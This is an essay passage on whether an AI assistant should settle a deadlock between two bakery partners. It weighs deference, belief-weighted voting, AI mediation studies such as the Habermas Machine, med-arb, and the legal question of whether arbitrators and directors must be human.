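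Rosa and Piet have a harder time than the hospitals checking their assistant's judgment. It may be very good at forecasting flour prices, but they need to know how good it is on the questions that divide them. Only a few of these come up each year, so it would take decades to collect enough to judge it. They could use its record with other shop owners who disagreed about footfall, if anyone had kept one. Otherwise, their best option is probably to count the people on Station Road.

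### Sympathy and precedent

Questions of law fall somewhere between fact and interest. Lawyers argue about them as though there were a right answer, and sometimes there is. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. The case came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded similarly, but the judges had been influenced by sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, and none worked.

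The same researchers later ran a similar test with GPT-5, which Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes. In the test case, a driver giving a friend a lift has an accident that injures the friend. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges who had considered the case did not. Both models are now old, and current ones are unlikely to do worse.

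A perfect score is impressive, but the researchers had to write cases with a correct answer so they could mark them, and appeals that divide good lawyers often don't have one. It is also unclear whether the judges in the war crimes case were making a mistake. Jason Willick's Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that their openness to legally irrelevant facts showed fallibility, wisdom, or possibly both. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote Posner and Saran's argument that departing from a rule can be a strength in a judge, which would make GPT the worse judge. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary they drafted with Claude, they conclude that AI should support human judges instead of replacing them.

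So whether the results show that the model is a better or worse judge depends on what judges are for. The experiments are encouraging if Rosa and Piet want someone to tell them what their partnership agreement requires. But Rosa and Piet may want someone who will notice that Piet gave up his savings to open the bakery, and think that it matters even though no clause mentions it. In that case, the experiments are a reason to hesitate.

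### A larger say for the better forecaster

The partners may not need to agree on who judges better if they can agree to go by whose predictions come true. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) work out how an AI system should act for two people with different beliefs. Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum with fixed weights assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. Critch and Russell proved that when people disagree about this, fixed weights can leave both of them expecting less than they would under another policy.

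In their example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If their robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their values can't carry out the plan, because the colour doesn't change what the cake is worth to either of them. With roughly equal weights it always splits the cake, and with very unequal weights it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

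Critch and Russell's theorem covers every Pareto-optimal plan, meaning one where no other plan would raise one person's expected result without lowering the other's. Under any such plan, the AI system judges how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs. It also multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what the system has since observed. Suppose Rosa and Piet each start with a weight of 0.5, and Rosa gives an event a probability of 0.8 while Piet gives it 0.2. If the system observes the event, Rosa's weight becomes 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8) and Piet's becomes 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2), so her wishes count four times as much as his. If it observes that the event didn't happen, his count four times as much as hers.

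This could help with the three shops. Rosa rated Mill Street 10, Canal Street 7 and Station Road 5, and Piet rated them 2, 4 and 5. Suppose the town council votes on Thursday on a tram line that would pass none of them, and the partners disagree about the result as above. Mill Street has the highest weighted sum if Rosa's ratings get four times the weight of Piet's, and Station Road does if Piet's get four times the weight of Rosa's. The table compares this plan with two others, using each partner's own forecast.

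| Plan | Rosa expects | Piet expects |
|---|---|---|
| Canal Street for certain | 7 | 4 |
| Coin toss between Mill Street and Station Road | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Mill Street if the tram line passes, otherwise Station Road | 9 | 4.4 |

Both partners prefer the bet to the compromise and to a coin toss, and each can accept it on Wednesday without admitting that the other knows more about trams.

The plan depends on some demanding assumptions. Each partner must know what the other believes and still not want to change their mind. Critch and Russell also note that the partners must be willing to honour the plan after the bet is settled, when the loser will regret it. The weights can also become very unequal. If Rosa wins three such bets in a row, her wishes count 64 times as much as Piet's, even on questions that have nothing to do with trams. Piet agreed to the risk, but it is odd that a few bad forecasts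 should make his need for a bigger kitchen count for so little.

The result also gives the assistant a smaller role than Raz's theory would. The assistant compares how accurate the two people's beliefs prove to be, and doesn't use its own view of the tram line. If it has a better forecast, it should presumably tell them both. If they both believe it, they will share a forecast, so the weights will stay equal whatever the council does, and Harsanyi's fixed weights will be correct.

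### What counts as a better answer

The view is harder to defend for an interest split, where the sides want or value different things. Raz's test is whether each person would act more in line with their own reasons by obeying. Piet's reasons include his wish for a bigger kitchen, and a ruling for Mill Street wouldn't get him one. Both partners do have a reason to sign some lease by Friday, and neither can do it alone. Cyr's *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* gives solving such coordination problems as an example of what authority is good for. But a coin toss would also get a lease signed by Friday, so the need for a decision doesn't show that the assistant's decision would be better than any other.

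Political philosophers have made a similar point about elections. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's test fails to capture when a democratic government is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that one can't fully explain the authority of democratic decisions by how sound they tend to be. Voters who lose an election don't usually conclude that the winners were wiser, but most still accept the result. Rosa and Piet gave each other equal votes when they founded the bakery, without first testing each other's business sense. An assistant that overrode one of those votes because it judged better would ignore the terms on which they became partners.

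Raz's independence condition allows for this, since it exempts matters that people should decide for themselves. Cyr goes further, arguing that for some decisions, being right matters less than making the decision ourselves, or than having a responsible moral agent make it after taking its meaning seriously. Cyr adds that an issue belongs to this group only if people treat it that way, not by nature. Choosing a flour supplier probably doesn't belong there, selling the bakery might, and a ten-year lease could be treated either way. Placani doubts that people can always settle such questions, because there may be no common scale for comparing a better location with the value of choosing for oneself.

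Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that people who disagree about what they want often share an aim, a past practice or a body of law, any of which can be used to judge which option is better. If the partnership agreement says that the bakery exists to make a profit, choosing a shop is largely a matter of forecasting takings, which an AI system may well do better than the partners. If the partners have always chosen a short walk to work over saving a few hundred euros in rent, the system can apply the same priority again. Posner and Saran's experiments suggest that it would do so more consistently than a person would.

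The reply works only for some disputes. A shared aim can't settle questions it doesn't cover. If Rosa's walk to work counts as well as profit, somebody has to decide how many euros it is worth. The partners will also open only one shop, so they will never learn what the other location would have earned. That means the assistant can't build up the kind of record that a radiologist builds through follow-up.

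Past practice helps only when the new case resembles the old one. Piet may say that a ten-year lease is nothing like a few hundred euros in rent, and they can't tell from the earlier decisions whether he is right. The law doesn't always provide an answer either. Even a trustee's duty of impartiality leaves open which rule to choose. Some judges and scholars hope that language models can make legal interpretation more objective by supplying evidence of what ordinary people take a text to mean. Pruss and Allen call that hope a false promise in *Against AI Jurisprudence*.

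The assistant can therefore help Rosa and Piet a lot without choosing for them. It might tell them that Station Road would probably earn 4,000 euros a year more, and that Mill Street would save Rosa forty minutes a day. If they have agreed that profit comes first, it can also tell them which shop to choose. Otherwise, it has no better claim than either of them to say whether her forty minutes are worth the money.

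## The view that the AI should help people agree and leave the decision to them

The assistant may not be able to judge whether Rosa's forty minutes a day are worth 4,000 euros a year to the bakery, but it can ask her what she would accept in return. Perhaps she would sign for Station Road if she could start an hour later and the bakery paid for a taxi when her knee is bad. Piet would then get his bigger kitchen, and nobody would need to break a tie.

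Defenders of mediation think that many groups are deadlocked because they haven't yet thought of an option that everyone could accept. May's theorem shows that equal votes on two leases must give a tie, but it assumes that the two leases are the only choices, and a mediator tries to add better ones.

They also think that a settlement the partners write themselves needs no further authority. In mediation, Piet reads the terms before he agrees and can refuse them, whereas on the consent view he promises to obey an answer before he knows what it is. The assistant in mediation therefore needs no right to decide anything.

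### How mediators work

Mediators distinguish a position, which is what somebody demands, from an interest, which is why they want it. At the Camp David talks in 1978, Egypt demanded the whole of the Sinai peninsula and Israel insisted on keeping part of it. No border could satisfy both demands. But Egypt mainly wanted sovereignty and Israel mainly wanted security, so Egypt got the land back and agreed to keep its army out of most of it.

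Jimmy Carter mediated those talks with a method that Simmons traces to the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*. One person writes a draft, and everyone else may only criticise it. *Overview of the One-Text Procedure* adds that critics should explain how and why the current draft is unacceptable. The drafter then revises it and asks for criticism again. Nobody has to abandon a proposal of their own, and the drafter learns something about the interests behind each objection.

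A mediator can also talk to each side in private, which mediators call a caucus. Suppose Rosa would accept Station Road for an extra 200 euros a month, and Piet would pay up to 300. If Rosa reveals her figure, Piet has no reason to offer more, so she asks for 400. Piet hides his limit for the same reason and offers 100, and both conclude that no deal is possible. A mediator who has heard both true figures in confidence knows that a deal is possible and can propose 250.

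### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to automate this work is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It combines a language model that writes statements with another that predicts how much a particular person will like them. *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer, fills in some details from the study's supplementary materials. A session on one question takes about fifteen minutes:

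1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The writing model produces 16 candidate statements for the whole group.
3. The predicting model takes each person's opinion and estimates how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, as if the members had voted.
5. The members see four statements and rank them. The same method picks a winner from their real votes.
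6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, and the members vote again.
7. They choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. Suppose two members rank three statements ABC, two rank them CAB and one ranks them BCA. A beats B by four votes to one, B beats C by three to two, and C beats A by three to two, so the majorities form a circle. The method then looks for chains of wins, each only as strong as its weakest win. A's direct win over B has a strength of 4, and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 3, so A finishes above B. But C's direct win over A and the chain from A through B to C both have a strength of 3, so A and C tie.

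Tessler and colleagues chose this method partly because it prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Their main article does not specify a tie-breaker. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, breaks ties by drawing ballots at random, so a system like this may sometimes choose a draft at random. In a group of five, this affects only which draft the members see or criticise next. With two people, it could matter all the time. If Rosa and Piet rank the drafts in opposite orders, every contest ends one to one, and the tie-breaker picks the draft.

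### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The other members preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had instructions and the promise of a bonus, but they were amateurs and their groups had no round of criticism, so the comparison provides little evidence about professionals. Even these amateurs did about as well as the system at bringing their groups closer together.

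The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of the group on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20. Average agreement rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the gain is roughly equal to one person changing sides in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change among another 372 people who read one another's opinions without a mediator, so the mediation evidently had some effect, though a modest one.

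The results on minorities are mixed. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. An analysis of the wording found that the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 per cent, and the revised statements gave them 36 per cent. The participants themselves tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Someone in the minority could therefore see their criticism in the final text and still have fewer people agree with them than before.

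The main results held up in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people recruited to represent the UK population. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, but not on Brexit, where views were probably more entrenched.

This early result came from a system that used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and current models would surely write better statements. But better statements would not solve the main problem in a deadlock, which is that endorsing one commits nobody to doing anything. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Rosa and Piet could both give the top rating to a paragraph explaining why she wants Mill Street and he wants Station Road, and still not have agreed where to open their shop.

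### Criticism since 2024

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned why people had trusted the system. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argued that participants may have thought it objective because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* also examines the values built into the design. Volpe thinks the system has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for good discussion and never proposed organising discussion to produce it.

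This last objection seems less serious for two bakers with a deadline than for a democracy, which can leave many disagreements open. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, also objects that the experiments measured agreement but not mutual respect, trust or empathy. That objection applies to the bakers as well as to a democracy, because Rosa and Piet will have to share a kitchen after they sign. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) accepts that people who deal only with a mediator may miss the chance to build trust in each other.

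They also warn that the predicting model may be less accurate for people who struggle to explain their views or who write in non-standard English. If Piet writes awkwardly, the system may misjudge which drafts he would like and never show him the best one. They suggest letting people see and correct the predictions.

The good results for minorities may not carry over to large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

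### A statement for every sizeable group

A large association could ask for several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) presents a method that produces a list of k statements for n people and guarantees that every sizeable group is represented. If at least n/k people would all approve of some statement, then at least one of them must approve of a statement on the list. This condition is called justified representation. With 100 members and five statements, a group needs at least 20 people to qualify.

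In each round, a language model looks for the statement that n/k of the people would support most strongly. The method adds that statement to the list, sets those n/k people aside as represented, and repeats the search among the rest.

The guarantee follows from the order in which people leave. Suppose a group of 20 members would all approve of the same statement. Everyone has left after five rounds, so there must be a first round in which someone from the group left. All 20 were still there when that round began, so at least one statement had the approval of 20 people. The method must therefore have chosen a statement that all 20 people leaving in that round approved of, including at least one member of the group.

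The proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and correctly predicts who would approve of it. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves guarantees for models whose answers are only approximately right, and for lists with a limited total length.

If a committee is split five to five and each side can agree on a statement, a list of two statements would include one for each side. This is a good way to start a mediation because it shows each side what the other wants, in words the other side accepts. But the committee would still be deadlocked. If it asks for a single statement, the guarantee covers only a group of all ten members, so it doesn't apply unless they already agree.

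### Five minutes to divide a budget

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested AI facilitators in live discussions. In November 2025, 879 people in groups of three helped divide 7,200 dollars among nine charities. Each group did three rounds, with three charities in each. In each round, members privately proposed a division of the budget, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, then privately proposed a division again. They knew that groups with more agreement would have more influence over the real donations.

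In one experiment, 204 people tried facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. In another, 675 people had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini. Gemini mainly summarised in one of those two rounds. In the other, it followed a list of principles that called for it to step in when, for example, people agreed too quickly or gave no reasons.

Neither style significantly increased consensus compared with having no facilitator. This may be because the median group reached the maximum score of 100 after discussion, which left little room for improvement. The participants had few real conflicts of interest, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a facilitator could help two people who are deadlocked.

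People still preferred having a facilitator, especially if they cared about the outcome. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but Parisi and colleagues found no sign of this in the transcripts or surveys.

| | No facilitator | Summaries | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (variance within a group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
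| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The facilitators also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Nobody had told the facilitators to disfavour it. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that facilitators often repeated a division that one member had suggested. An unusual proposal could then become everyone else's starting point.

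The researchers did not design the experiment to measure these shifts, and they call the analysis exploratory, so the exact figures need confirmation. But the mechanism is plausible and would be hard for participants to notice, because someone who hears a facilitator repeat a colleague's suggestion will probably take it for a summary.

### Whether steering is a hidden decision

The assistant could steer the bakers in the same way. Both would accept any payment between 200 and 300 euros a month. If the assistant proposes 220, Piet gets most of the benefit of the deal, and if it proposes 280, Rosa does. Both would probably sign either proposal, because each is better than no deal. They would have decided to settle, but the assistant would have decided how to divide 100 euros a month between them.

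The AI could have as much influence through what it leaves out. If it never suggests renting a separate kitchen near Mill Street, the partners may never consider that option. Even the order of the documents can matter. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours AI facilitation, cites evidence that language models' summaries change with the order of the contributions. The paper also warns against reaching consensus too early.

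Defenders can answer that human mediators steer people too. *A 4-Site Public Deliberation Project on the Acceptability of Youth Self-Consent* examined facilitators at four American meetings about HIV prevention trials. The facilitators were supposed to encourage compromise, but 38.4 per cent of their 242 remarks about it discouraged it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a human would be neutral. But a popular assistant could push thousands of couples and committees in the same direction, whereas human mediators err in different ones.

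A better answer is that the parties can refuse a deal. A biased arbitrator can impose a bad result on Piet, while a biased mediator needs his agreement. This protects him from any deal he knows is worse than no deal, but not from a poor share of a good deal or a mistaken belief that nothing better is available.

Some of the assistant's steering is easy to reduce. It could offer several drafts that favour different people, and summarise the letters twice, in opposite orders. The partners could agree beforehand that it will always propose the midpoint between their private limits, though each would then have a reason to exaggerate their own. They could also write down their own ideas before it suggests any. *Habermolt* (2026) instead has AI agents write and rank statements on their users' behalf. This saves time, but the less people write themselves, the harder it is to argue that the settlement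 rests on their authority alone.

### When the talks fail

Sometimes no option is acceptable to everyone. If Rosa would need 400 euros a month to accept Station Road and Piet can pay only 300, a mediator can help them discover this but cannot change it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly argues that deliberative approaches to politics tend to overlook the struggle for power between organised factions. Such factions may want incompatible things even when they understand each other's interests perfectly.

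A system that writes consensus statements can at least report that people disagree. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) instructs a language model to label each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, and to respect the majority's decision. If exactly half agree and half disagree, the model must call the consensus "ambiguous". That label is accurate for Rosa and Piet, but the landlords still want an answer by Friday.

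Mediators can reply that failing to agree is also a choice, and that partners who cannot find any terms for sharing a shop may be better off not sharing one. This is sometimes true, but it will not comfort Piet if he has put his savings into the business. A more persuasive reply is that failed talks often leave a smaller disagreement than the one they started with. If Rosa and Piet have agreed on Station Road, a later start and a monthly payment, but not on whether to set it at 280 or 300 euros, a coin toss costs the loser at most 20 euros a month, which even people who would never toss a coin for a ten-year lease might accept.

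Mediation therefore works well as a first step, but the partners still need to know how the deadlock will be resolved if it fails. The obvious candidate to break the tie is the assistant, because it has just spent an evening learning about their dispute.

### The mediator who may later decide

Lawyers call this arrangement med-arb. The parties try mediation, and if it fails, a third party makes a binding decision. *Med-Arb and Arb-Med* (Lu, 2022) cites a survey of international arbitration in which almost half the respondents preferred arbitration combined with another method, up from 34 per cent three years earlier. Using one person as both mediator and arbitrator is more controversial. It saves the time and money a newcomer would need to learn the case, but it can also spoil the mediation.

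Because the mediator had no power over her, Rosa admitted to the mediator that she would accept 200 euros a month. If the mediator may later set the payment, admitting this could leave her with only 200, so she says 350. Piet, who would pay 300, says 150 for the same reason. The mediator now sees no possible deal, although there is one, and may have to impose a decision that the partners could have avoided.

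The American Arbitration Association's *Single-Neutral Dual-Role Processes*, guidance from 2025, lists this loss of candour among its concerns. It adds that what one side says in private may influence the later ruling, even unconsciously, although the other side never had a chance to challenge it. It advises a third party to take on both roles only if the parties jointly ask for it, understand the risks and consent in writing.

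An AI system could help the partners avoid this problem more cheaply. They would have to pay a second human to read the file, but they could start a new copy of the assistant in minutes. One copy would mediate, and its record of the private conversations would stay closed. Another copy would decide, using only documents that both partners had seen. Rosa could then speak freely, provided she trusted that the two copies were separate. An assistant that already has access to both partners' post would be suitable only with strict limits on what it could read.

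Lu describes another solution, in which the arbitrator decides first and seals the award in an envelope. The parties then mediate without knowing the award, and they open the envelope only if they fail to agree. Nothing they say in mediation can affect the award, so they have less reason to hide the truth. When one human fills both roles, though, the parties may take the mediator's suggestions as hints about the award. Wolters Kluwer's *'Switching hats'* reports the criticism that such hints can push people into settling. If the mediator were a copy of the assistant that had never seen the award, it could not give such hints.

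But the result in the envelope has to stay secret. Rosa could preview it by asking the same model at home, as she could with any binding decision by an AI system, and she would then know whether she needs to compromise.

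## The view that only an accountable person may decide

Suppose one copy of the assistant mediates, a second copy chooses Station Road, and the landlord there goes bankrupt in March. Rosa, who wanted Mill Street, asks who will answer for the choice. Neither copy can compensate her, lose a client or be ashamed.

People who hold this view would let an AI system read the file, summarise it and recommend a shop, but they want a person to make the decision and answer for it. For Rosa and Piet, that person might be their accountant. The view rests on three separate arguments: that somebody must answer for the decision, that the loser deserves reasons from a person able to give them, and that it is wrong to be ruled by a machine one cannot challenge, even when it decides well.

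### Somebody to answer for it

If the accountant chooses badly, the partners can ask her why she overlooked the letter about the landlord, and they can take their business elsewhere. Knowing this beforehand gives her a reason to be careful. An AI system has no fees or clients of its own to lose. Its developer does, but the developer knows nothing about Mill Street and probably tells customers in its terms of use to check important answers themselves.

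Lazar warns that complex computer systems make it easy to hide who is responsible for a decision. An adequate explanation would therefore show what part each person played in the result and trace the power to decide back to whoever granted it. In the bakery, this is easy to trace because both partners asked the assistant and both signed the lease. They are therefore answerable to the landlord and to their employees, but this does little for Rosa, who signed only because she had promised to obey.

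Human arbitrators are less accountable than this argument suggests. In the United States and England, a losing party generally cannot sue an arbitrator for deciding carelessly. A careless arbitrator mostly risks a worse reputation and less future work. Those risks are greatest when people expect to deal with each other again, so an accountant who does the bakery's books every year has more to lose than a stranger chosen from a list.

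### Reasons the decider relied on

An assistant can write a page of reasons in seconds, but the person who lost wants to know the reasons that produced the decision. Lazar distinguishes a justification, which shows that a decision was permissible, from an explanation, which tells people how and why somebody reached it. If the assistant picks Station Road because Piet's message came last and then writes about footfall, it may justify the choice without explaining how it was made.

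Lazar imagines a town that appoints a thousand litter constables. A computer system chooses them in secret and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, and the passer-by cannot find out whether the appointment is real. Lazar argues that even a constable the town did appoint has no authority over the passer-by in this case, because people must be able to check that those with power hold it rightfully and use it properly.

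This argument does not by itself show that the decider must be human. Lazar thinks that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community that authorised them, and only secondarily to the person who lost. No political community authorised anyone to choose a lease for Rosa and Piet. The explanations Lazar asks for cover which rules and evidence the decider used, whether it treated like cases alike, and whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result. A computer system can in principle supply all of these. It may do better than a person on the last point, because the partners can give a fresh copy of the assistant the same letters in a different order, whereas the accountant can't forget her first reading.

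### Good results from a machine nobody can challenge

Lazar argues that deciding well is not enough to justify a machine's authority, because people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Lazar also argues that someone who makes every choice by horoscope and happens to do very well has less control over their own life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

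Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applies a similar idea to public decisions that depend on algorithms. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for both. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space, so very different products sit side by side. This reduces waste, and the workers know roughly what the system is for, but they cannot find anything without its directions. That may be acceptable in a warehouse. But when a system has coercive power over people, Danaher thinks they must be able to examine the factors behind its decisions, not just know its general purpose.

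Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle such systems, because they may catch tax evaders whom human officials would miss and may be less biased. These benefits must be weighed against the loss of participation. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, questions the argument itself. Volkov argues that secrecy makes human government illegitimate because it leads officials to violate their own duties and people's rights, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. This reasoning does not settle the case of a tie-breaker, because Rosa and Piet owe each other fair dealing and do not escape this duty by handing the decision to software.

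*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) gives the most thorough case for doubting that people have a right to have a human decide. Huq considers four possible grounds for the right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the quality of the reasoning, and harmful effects on society. Huq concludes that none supports a general right. Human minds are hard to inspect too, and people often cannot say why they chose as they did. In Flint, Michigan, residents pressured officials into giving up a very effective program for finding defective water pipes, and the people who replaced it found far fewer. Huq also describes an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. To address such errors, Huq proposes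 a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality.

Yet Huq writes about decisions that governments make in large numbers, with enough past data to test predictions. Huq would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision requires a moral judgement. The bakery has no such data for choosing a lease, and comparing Rosa's walk with Piet's kitchen is not a prediction. So one can accept Huq's whole argument and still want a person to settle an interest split.

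### The award that cited invented cases

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, decided on 22 April 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award because its legal reasoning depended on sources that did not exist. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

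The dispute was about payment for empty places. Centre de Santé Osman provides care homes for adults on behalf of Quebec's public health service. It signed two agreements in August 2019 and said it received nothing until its first resident arrived, although several places were officially available. The claim was for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars. The health authority refused to pay in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November. Under a national agreement, Osman or the association representing it then had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement. The association gave notice in August 2024.

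The two sides chose an arbitrator from a list of ten names in the agreement. He heard them for half a day in July 2025, and a month later he dismissed the claim because the notice had come too late. Osman and the association had argued that a contract could not shorten the three years the law allows for such claims. The arbitrator held that the 90-day limit was valid, citing an article, three court rulings and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers of the three rulings led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the earlier award did not exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit set by the Labour Code, not by a contract. The arbitrator cited nothing else to support his own reasoning.

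A Quebec judge cannot annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, so Sheehan rejected the challenge to the 90-day limit. He also pointed out that the Court of Appeal had upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction dispute in 2012. The arbitrator had not cited that decision, but it gave his conclusion some support.

The judge set aside the award because the arbitrator had not followed the procedure the parties had agreed on. They had chosen him, so they could expect him to make the decision himself. The health authority objected that nobody had brought expert evidence of AI use, but civil cases require proof only that something is more likely than not. From the invented sources, the judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. He quoted the maxim "he who decides must hear", which means that a party gets a real hearing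 only from the person who will decide the case. Barry Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, writes that the ruling was based on a breach of this principle. However, the claimants had withdrawn their complaint that they had been denied a hearing, and the judge relied on the rule about agreed procedure.

Sheehan considered writing the reasons to be part of deciding. He quoted an earlier appeal ruling that judges often discover a first impression was wrong when they try to give reasons for it. This was his answer to the objection that the invented sources prove only carelessness, since the arbitrator may have made up his mind at the hearing and used a chatbot only to write up the result. If the arbitrator had looked up the five sources, he would have found nothing and might have reconsidered. Sheehan's view seems right, and it explains why courts excuse an arbitrator's own mistakes but did not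 excuse this one, since the parties had accepted the risk that he would be wrong but not the risk that a program would reason in his place.

The judge did not rule out AI in arbitration. Arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and translators and may consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons. He distinguished court rulings about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool for Canadian visa applications, because the evidence there showed that an officer had made the decision. An award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI very little or only on a minor point. A court hearing an appeal, which can examine whether the decision was right, might also uphold an award despite a procedural fault. In this case, the parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

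Some of the judge's general warnings about AI are less convincing. He wrote that computer programs follow programmed logic to a predetermined result, which is a poor description of a language model. He also wrote that information entered into an AI tool joins its database and may reach other users, but that depends on the service.

He did not have to consider parties who knowingly agree to an AI draft, as customers of the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator do. His reasoning starts from what the parties chose, so it supports the consent view at least as well as the view that only a person may decide.

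### Whether an arbitrator has to be human

Some countries have statutes on whether an arbitrator must be human. French law on domestic arbitration allows only a natural person (a human being, not a company) to act as arbitrator, and Dutch law also refers to natural persons. English law makes an arbitrator's authority personal and ends it when the arbitrator dies, which implies a human arbitrator but does not strictly require one. Neither the United Nations model law nor the US Federal Arbitration Act defines an arbitrator as human. Where a statute does not address the question, two companies could argue that they may appoint whatever they like. An opponent could answer that the duty to disclose conflicts of interest makes sense only for a person.

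The winner may also need to enforce the award in another country. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards, with a few exceptions. One exception applies when the tribunal or procedure did not match the parties' agreement. Wolters Kluwer points out that the Quebec rule closely resembles this exception, and that most courts apply the exception only to defects that were serious or that affected the award. If both companies had agreed to an AI arbitrator, this exception would not help the loser. But a court may also refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy, and a judge might decide that an award made by no human does so. The winner could then be unable to collect in the country where the loser keeps its money, even if the award is valid in the country where it was made.

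The European Union's AI Act regulates the system instead of the arbitrator. Its high-risk category includes AI systems meant to help courts interpret facts and apply the law. It also includes similar systems meant for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges, but humans must still make the final decision. A general assistant that two bakers ask about a lease probably falls outside the category, because its developer did not design it for dispute resolution bodies.

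Company law raises the same question about directors. In October 2025 news outlets reported that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, had given an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons, as does the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Unless a special rule for the fund provides otherwise, SKAI's vote seems to have only as much force as the human directors choose to give it. The vote's legal status matters most when the human directors are deadlocked. If eight of them split four to four, the decision depends on whether SKAI's vote counts, and the losing side has good reason to go to court.

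### When the signature is a formality

If the law requires a human to decide, the easiest way to comply is to find one who will sign. An accountant could glance at the assistant's answer for two minutes and sign it, and Rosa would have an accountable person, at least on paper.

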